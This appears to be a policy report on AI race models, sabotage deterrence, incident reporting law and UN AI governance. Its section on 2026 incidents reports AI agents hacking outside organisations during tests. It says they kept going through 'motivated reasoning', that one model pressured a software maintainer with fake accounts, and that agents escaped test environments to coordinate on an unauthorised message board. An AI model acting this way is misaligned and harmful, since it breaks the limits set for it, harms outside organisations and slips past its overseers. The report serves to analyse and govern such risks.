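Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The top speed of development is 1, and safety research advances at a fixed rate g. Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing means developing at speed g. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

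A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of profits, where 1 − g is the extra speed gained by racing and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms advance together. Both firms prefer joint pacing when the effective hazard is at least this large. The effective hazard is the constant level of danger that would make racing as unattractive as the changing danger the firms face. If g is 0.6, α − β is 0.1 and time is measured in years, racing adds 4 percentage points to annual profit growth, so the firms prefer to pace if the hazard is at least 4 per cent a year.

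The firms may race even if they would prefer to pace. If each can see the other's capabilities, a hazard of 4 per cent is enough to make pacing stable, because a firm that speeds up will soon face a racing rival. But racing also remains stable until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 12 per cent if α is 0.3. Between 4 and 12 per cent, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. A firm that slows down alone in that range may lose its lead.

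Pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities, and AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. Suppose future profits lose value at 20 per cent a year and the hazard is constant, with the other figures as before. At a hazard of 6 per cent, pacing can last if firms discover a breach within about 1.9 years. At 4.5 per cent, they have to discover it within about five months. At 12 per cent or more, pacing can last however long discovery takes, though racing can too.

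This reverses Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about information. In their model, each team chooses its precautions once, so it can use news about a rival only to decide how much to cut them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so each has a reason to behave responsibly when others are watching. Tan expects both effects at different times. If a state can confirm that its rival is far from deploying, it can be careful, but if it sees its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system first.

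The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. They would race even at a constant risk of disaster just below 4 per cent a year, which adds up to about a one in three chance over ten years. Firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would pace at lower levels of danger. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to carry on. Pacing is therefore easier to begin early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

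The three recent models differ mainly in what one side achieves by stopping alone. In Tan's model, it achieves nothing because the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that stops may still win, and then the AI is safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stops holds back the most advanced AI until its rival catches up, and the rival may then choose to stop as well. Tan's assumption fits two states that are equally advanced and close to finishing. The other two models are more realistic when one developer is clearly ahead or neither is close to finishing.

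### How much winning is worth

All these results depend on the winner's advantage. If a state that loses to a safe rival gets 0.3 instead of 0, perhaps through cheaper medicines or trade, a state in the two-state game benefits from breaking a pause only if C is below 1.33, rather than 2.33.

Those who expect the leader to gain a very large advantage argue that AI could speed up its own development, turning a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that the winner could neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons by finding its submarines and mobile missiles, or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Other sceptics expect spies to erode any lead, and point out that new inventions still have to be manufactured and bought by the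 military.

Past experience gives some support to sceptics of a decisive advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. More recently, Chinese AI developers have stayed within months of American ones despite having far fewer chips. But neither case involved a technology that could improve itself, so believers can reasonably say that nobody has tested their claim.

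### What experts and governments believe

The size of the risk matters even more. If each racer added a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 15, a racer would gain from breaking a pause whenever C was below 9. At 30 per cent, it would gain only if C was below 0.67.

Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15 per cent is their own judgement based on surveys, not a result from any one of them. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 AI researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Median estimates for extinction itself were often around 5 per cent.

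A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives higher estimates for a broader set of harms. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the following five years, over several rounds in which they saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. The experts estimated that, if organisations and governments carried on as they were, the chance of catastrophe would be 21.5 per cent from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6 per cent from competition between developers. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is only ten times the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya. The dangerous capabilities category also included deliberate misuse by people, so neither figure is an estimate of the chance of loss of control.

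The models also need an estimate of how much of the risk would disappear if developers slowed down, which surveys rarely provide. Saeri and colleagues came closest to providing one when they asked the experts to assume practical safety measures. The experts still put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities above 10 per cent, so they expected those measures to remove no more than about half of the danger.

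States decide whether to race based on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Suppose both states put C at 5, but one thinks each racer adds a 15 per cent risk and the other thinks 3 per cent. The first will keep a mutual pause but the second will break it, so one sceptical government is enough to start a race, even if the other is right about the danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have begun to take the danger seriously. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Their evidence is weaker for the years since. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think policymakers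 are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it directly.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether the two countries are in a race to superintelligence. They see little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to get there first, and they point out that Washington would hardly have allowed sales of powerful H200 chips to China if it were consistently racing. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, but Rendall and colleagues are right to warn that China may decide it has to race if American officials act as though it already is.

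### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to restrain governments that do not fear losing control of AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Schmidt founded SCSP, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

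The two-state game shows why the idea is attractive. If C is 1, a state that breaks a mutual pause expects 0.7. Suppose its rival has a probability q of wrecking the project and would then win the race safely. The state now expects 0.7(1 − q). If q is more than 29 per cent, this is less than the 0.5 it would get by pausing. Even if C is zero, a q above 41 per cent is enough. Sabotage can therefore deter even a government that does not believe in catastrophe, and it need not be certain to work. But it must leave the racer worse off than before, because a state would lose nothing by trying to race if sabotage only restored the earlier balance.

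Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop a large AI programme. Bombing data centres would be more reliable, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless computing. Rendall and colleagues allow that a government might take the risk if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The forecasters Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised their own objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

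Timing is a further weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government that waits too long loses the chance to act, and one that acts too soon may start a war over a project that would have failed. Both mistakes are likely because a rival's progress is hard to measure, and satellites cannot count AI capabilities as easily as missiles. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island's chip factories supply both sides.

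### The 2026 calls to pace development

Leaders of AI companies had long warned about the technology while developing it as fast as they could. Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By the middle of the year he was putting more emphasis on how slowly government moves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

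In September, Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Separately, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had urged the US government, in a statement dated July, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

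Earlier appeals had come mostly from outside the leading companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading developers carried on. Musk signed the letter, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

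Companies can easily make statements of support, and Musk's record shows how little such statements can mean. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, when racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so a public commitment could help if rivals believed it.

#### China

The most common objection to a moratorium is that Chinese developers would continue their work. After the 2025 appeal, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the head of Alibaba, who had just announced investments of more than $53 billion on a path towards superintelligence.

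A lead would let American developers slow down for a limited time at modest risk, even if Chinese developers did not. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and continue at full speed while American developers slow to 60 per cent, the gap closes by 0.4 months every month and disappears after about a year and a half. The lead might last longer, because Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying American models, and they would have less to copy.

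Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same reasoning in 2024 to argue for racing. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, give up part of it to work on safety when the danger was greatest, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that an American government might not want to give up any of its lead for safety. The second objection is also a problem for the companies, since a government that wants to win could press them to speed up again.

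#### Incumbents

Critics including the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. The effect would depend on the rule. If every developer had to stop at once, the leaders would keep their lead and face less competition. A limit on how far any system may advance beyond safety research would hold back only the most advanced developers, so others could catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. But the model has only two firms, so it cannot show whether safety rules would be too expensive for newcomers.

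#### Antitrust law

American companies that agreed to slow AI development together could also violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without weighing their benefits. A safety motive might not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

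Companies may still slow down independently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have no contract with each other, and they keep to a slower pace because each can see what the other is doing. Competitors that exchanged this information directly could appear to be colluding. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, could work inside the companies and report on their progress before they release anything. The government could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing one rule on every developer, but Trump played down the September calls and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China.

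## AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026

Two months before the September calls to slow AI development, developers began disclosing that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The developers did not intend these intrusions and no government was behind them, so the cases help show whether AI can cause transboundary harm by accident.

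### The incidents

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. Its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after that disclosure and announced three cases on 30 July. It announced a fourth in September. Meta disclosed a case in early August. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) notes that Google confirmed a case in September only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

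The best-documented case is Australian, because the government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from them. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

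| Developer | Affected | Reported damage | Time to disclosure | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Australian government | Access to non-public statistics and file names; one test file left on the server | 12 weeks | Unintentional |
| Anthropic | At least four organisations, countries not public | Access to a production database; malicious software on 15 systems | Up to eight months | Testing error, plus faults in the models' behaviour |
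| Google | Three companies, countries not public | Reportedly no loss of data | About four months | Gemini took real websites for part of the test |
| Meta | One company, country not public | Not public | Not public | Testing error |

Only the Australian case in the table clearly involved harm across a border. The other victims may have been in the United States, like the developers. Most of the damage figures come from the companies responsible, which had an interest in reporting little damage. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data in its first three cases. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached personal information, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, agreed that the direct effects were minor. Services Australia could delete the test file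 and close the gap in its defences, so on this evidence the harm was largely repairable.

The security firm Irregular ran tests for three of the four developers (Anthropic, Google and Meta) in which models unexpectedly reached the internet. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, quotes Meta blaming a "misconfiguration", the word Anthropic also used. Errors in one contractor's tests exposed at least eight organisations to the models of three competing developers. This is a milder systemic risk than NotPetya, because the same mistake recurred in separate places and no intrusion is known to have caused the others.

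A bad connection explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why they kept going. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own security and two faults in its models. The faults are "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The Medicare case is more worrying than the contractor's tests in this respect, because OpenAI's agent was doing research and had no hacking exercise to confuse with reality.

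Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It found no real-world harm and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

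### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Under the no-harm rule of international law, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other states. The rule's best-known case, the Trail Smelter arbitration, also involved a private company, whose smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide over farmland in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000 for damage up to 1932, and a tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal ordered controls on the smelter's emissions and held that no state may let anyone use its territory to injure another state by fumes, when the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

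Unauthorised access to some health statistics would probably not meet the first condition. A claim against the United States would also be difficult because OpenAI is a private company. Canada had agreed to take responsibility for the smelter, but a company's conduct normally counts as its government's only if the government directed or controlled it. Otherwise the government must take reasonable care, which depends on what it knew or should have known. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that killed more than 40 British sailors, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

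Nothing suggests that the American government knew of the Medicare breach in June, when OpenAI itself had apparently not noticed it. The government will find it harder to call the next such accident unforeseeable, because four leading American AI companies have now reported similar ones.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in more detail in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. Under the articles, states should authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the risks, consult the countries that might be harmed and warn them without delay in an emergency. The articles are not a treaty, although courts and governments cite them. They cover only activities that risk significant harm through their "physical consequences". An agent that shut down a hospital's equipment might meet that test, but one that copied a file probably would not.

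The British incident would make a simpler legal case than the Australian one because AISI is part of the government, and a state answers for its own agencies even when they exceed their instructions. If the software maintainer had been abroad and had suffered serious damage, the maintainer's government would not have needed to show that Britain had supervised a private company badly. The distinction between government agencies and private companies matters much less in space law, where states are responsible for private operators as well.

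### The nuclear convention of 1986

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it took effect a month later. They could move fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. Agreement was also easier because the convention requires states to report accidents but does not limit what they build.

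A state must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk the time, place and nature of the accident. The state has this duty even when a private company runs the plant, so each government has to make its companies report to it. Members must also keep a contact point open at all hours. OpenAI had no equivalent contact point to call in Australia, though it could have done more than write to an inbox for tip-offs.

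The convention has more than 130 parties but a mixed record. Japan informed the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, yet South Korea complained the next month that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without telling it first. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to be dangerous. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report and lets the reporting state judge whether a release is significant.

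Neighbours can measure radiation for themselves, but they often cannot detect an AI agent. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's first three cases had not noticed the intrusions, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI. Victims of AI intrusions therefore need notification more than victims of fallout do, but a developer that stays silent is also less likely to be caught.

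### Which laws require AI incident reports

| Law | Main triggers | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Death, serious harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen models; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
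| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | State financial regulator | 72 hours |

The EU duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary code also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The two American laws apply to developers of frontier models, and Congress has passed no equivalent. Neither the EU duty nor the American laws require a company to warn a foreign government. A report to the EU's AI Office can help all 27 member states, and California may pass reports to the federal government, but neither arrangement would have informed the Australian government.

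California's law probably did not apply to the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt and the agent created no obvious risk of catastrophe. Even if it had applied, its 15-day deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days into that period. Counting from that date, a 15-day limit would have brought the warning forward by two weeks, and New York's 72-hour limit by nearly four weeks. To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents more closely.

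### Australia's response

The Australian government commissioned a review in September and accepted its 18 recommendations on 10 November. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious attacks were not designed for an AI agent that broke in during ordinary research. Uncertainty about how new this was delayed discussion of its wider importance.

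The review recommends that the government consider making it compulsory to report cyber incidents involving agents, and other "misaligned behaviour", by set deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting this recommendation created no duty and set no start date. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the legislation would create a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models.

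The government is also considering a crime of failing to prevent harm, for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from acting harmfully. The offence would depend on what the company did beforehand, which would avoid the question of what an AI agent intended. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June breach, and Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the planned laws would have covered it.

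Australia can enforce such rules most easily against companies that have customers or staff there. The review advises the government to encourage AI companies to open research and safety operations in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. But a small foreign company could damage an Australian system without having done business in the country.

### The case against compulsory reporting

Reports of break-ins are useful to attackers. OpenAI's email described a weakness that Services Australia had not yet repaired, and an office that collected hundreds of such messages would be an obvious target for spies. In January 2024 hackers entered a US cybersecurity agency system that held chemical plants' security assessments, although the agency found no evidence that they had copied any. The risk is smaller if the developer sends the technical details only to the victim and tells the regulator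 just that a breach has occurred, whom it affected and whether the danger is over.

Regulators might also receive far more reports than they could read. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023, and banks have long complained that the police follow up very few. AI developers could produce similar numbers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and closer review found the four known break-ins and nothing else as serious. Requiring developers to report every unexpected connection would therefore be useless. If they had to report only unauthorised entry into someone else's system, Anthropic would have filed four reports. Such a rule would also cover the Medicare breach, which California's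 focus on death and catastrophe leaves out.

A more difficult objection is that compulsory reporting could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its cases because it chose to search, and its first search missed one. If every discovery brings a fine or a prosecution, a company that keeps poor records may be better off than a careful one. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and those who report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The Australian review suggests similar protection for AI developers that disclose incidents and near misses. This protection would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a company could escape the proposed offence by reporting promptly. It would also have little effect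 on a company that never searches, so the law would need to require record-keeping and monitoring as well.

A company that fears embarrassment has most reason to delay disclosure when the news is worst, and a legal deadline would remove that choice. Opponents can also point out that voluntary disclosure worked reasonably well in July, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to examine 141,000 test runs within days. But OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the Medicare breach before it told Australia, and Google's case became public through a newspaper.

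Warning a foreign government may also mean giving up an intelligence advantage. If an American AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese ministry's computers, American intelligence agencies might not want Beijing to learn how it got in. The NSA faced a similar choice over whether to disclose the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The nuclear convention mostly avoids this conflict because a warning about fallout reveals little of military value, and because countries can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments negotiating a similar agreement on AI would probably demand an exemption for intelligence and military systems, which would leave out some of the most dangerous agents.

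## AI safety as a global public good and the United Nations process

When one country reports how an AI agent broke into a computer system, other countries can learn from the report at almost no extra cost. Much other work on AI safety can be shared in this way, so some scientists and governments call AI safety a global public good and want the United Nations to help provide it. The term fits some parts of AI safety much better than others.

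### The Venice statement and the Oxford paper

In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western computer scientists met in Venice for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. In a statement, they warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. They argued that because the risks are global, governments must "recognize AI safety as a global public good". Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls this the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists from East and West, though he co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting.

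The scientists wanted an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. They also wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves without human help. Independent funds would pay for research on safety and verification, and would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. That target is very ambitious, since a third of the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI companies in 2024 would be about $36 billion, roughly ten times the UN's regular annual budget.

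*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (March 2025), distinguishes safety itself from the tools that produce it. Its sixteen authors came from Oxford, Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. A low risk of an AI disaster is a public good because nobody can keep a country from benefiting. The necessary computers and specialists are not public goods, since whoever controls them can withhold them and one team's use leaves less for others.

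### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

Blomquist and colleagues apply the three types of public good to AI. They treat shared safety standards as a summation good, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link good, and technical breakthroughs as a best-shot good. The same approach gives different answers for four familiar parts of safety work:

| Part of AI safety | Can outsiders be excluded? | Whose contribution decides the result? |
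|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | The team with the best idea |
| Evaluation methods | Yes, if the owner keeps them private | The best test designer, then the least careful developer |
| Secure model weights | Not from the protection | The least secure developer |
| Restraint in development | No | The capable developer that holds back least |

Published safety research fits the theory of public goods best. If one team published a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, every developer could use it. But a company can also keep such a discovery secret, in which case it is not a public good.

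Evaluation methods are harder to share because publication can ruin them. Once a test's questions are online, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores become much less informative. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of academic knowledge, kept some questions private for this reason. A private test can still be a club good if a few governments and testers share it. But even an excellent test doesn't reduce the risk from a dangerous model if the developer doesn't run it.

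A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. Four of them each have a 95 per cent chance of preventing theft for a year, and the fifth has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that nobody steals any of the models is 41 per cent. Making one of the four more careful developers perfectly secure raises it only to 43 per cent, while bringing the fifth up to the others' standard raises it to 77 per cent. This protection loses most of its value if another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

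Restraint benefits everyone, but very few developers can supply it. Most UN members could not build a leading model, so their promise not to build one would add little safety. A pause could begin with the United States and China alone. Universal membership is more useful for spreading knowledge and protecting computer systems in countries that import AI.

### Shared duty, dangerous knowledge and poorer countries

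Blomquist and colleagues are wary of their own framework because, if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that control the most capable systems may feel less responsible for it. They suggest starting with national and regional rules, which make it clear who must do what. Nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed in roughly this way. For instance, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to stricter American rules before it influenced international ones.

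Another reply is to give states different duties. The UN's 1992 climate convention includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries should do more. The US Senate objected in 1997, voting 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries such as China. An AI agreement could divide duties by capability instead of wealth, which would give China much the same duties as the United States and remove that objection.

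Safety knowledge is also hard to share without sharing capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, owes much to safety researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions. It also made chatbots much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. A government that shared such a method with a rival would help the rival compete.

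Blomquist and colleagues include incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content among the safety work that developers can share without making models more capable. For more sensitive work, they suggest trusted intermediaries who would pass on the principles but not the technical details. American officials set a precedent with nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when they let the Soviet Union know about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use without making bombs more powerful. They did so because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. The most valuable research on controlling AI may be harder to separate from work on capabilities, since it requires a deep understanding of how advanced models work.

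Safety rules may also hold back poorer countries. An audit that costs $1 million is trivial for a developer with revenue of $10 billion but would take a fifth of the revenue of one that earns $5 million. The Venice statement partly avoids this problem by requiring only limited testing of less capable models. Few developers in poorer countries would soon build models capable enough to require stricter testing.

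Such thresholds do not determine who makes the rules or who gets access to the technology. Blomquist and colleagues cite critics who argue that the language of global public goods can hide inequality by letting powerful states present their own preferences as the common interest. Poorer countries have little reason to accept a promise that safe AI will eventually make everyone rich if they have no say in the meantime.

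### Safety that developers would pay for anyway

Safety is also partly a private good, because developers suffer from their own failures. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Even without a treaty, Cruise's failure gave its competitors a strong reason to be careful.

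Suppose a precaution costs a developer $30 million and prevents expected harm of $100 million. The developer will pay for it if the developer itself would bear more than 30 per cent of that harm. Companies have good reason to fix ordinary faults, because customers quickly notice an unreliable product, but much less reason to prevent rare disasters that fall mostly on strangers. A company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to consider the other 95 per cent of the damage from a $10 trillion accident.

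One company's accident can also hurt its competitors. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants because they feared that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry. The AI industry has a weaker equivalent, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices. Because companies themselves benefit from safety, governments have less need to pay for it, mainly where failures are frequent, visible and small enough for a company to survive.

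### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025 (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do. Both deal only with non-military AI. They follow from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in September 2024.

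The panel has 40 members. According to a United Nations press release, its task is to write an annual report that draws together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* says the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and will serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They include two Americans and two Chinese, the most the resolution allows from any one country. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

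The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and more than 70 members did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, according to The Republic (2026). The American delegate objected to the panel itself, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate. "Overreach" is a strong word for a panel that can only publish reports, although reports can influence what governments later regulate.

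Bengio and Ressa presented the panel's preliminary findings at a United Nations briefing before the first dialogue in July. In September the panel published a brief on AI agents. The brief described how OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board before breaking into Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It came out about two months after the incident, so the panel can respond faster than its annual schedule suggests.

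The closest precedent for the UN's AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed research for governments since 1988. Climate scientists can usually check one another's work because temperature records and climate models are widely available. Much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to a few companies, and the UN panel has no power to demand it, so its reviews may miss the dangers of models that companies use only internally. The AI panel's members can, however, reach conclusions that their own governments dislike, whereas governments must approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

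### The Global Dialogue

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). A three-minute speech from each state would have taken about eight and a half hours in total. The co-chairs produced a summary of the meeting, and participants did not have to make any commitments.

The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly harder task. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* notes that the dialogue's co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These talks fall well short of negotiating rules, but governments will use the results in their review of the Global Digital Compact. Negotiators added this provision late, and CADE considers it the most important change to the draft.

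Money is a problem for both bodies. Under the resolution, they depend on the UN Secretariat's existing resources, while the UN is cutting spending, and on voluntary contributions. The UN can invite every country to a meeting in New York, but a small country may have no AI specialist to send and no money for the flight.

### What governments want from the UN

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Delegations differed widely on what the UN should do about AI.

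#### The United States

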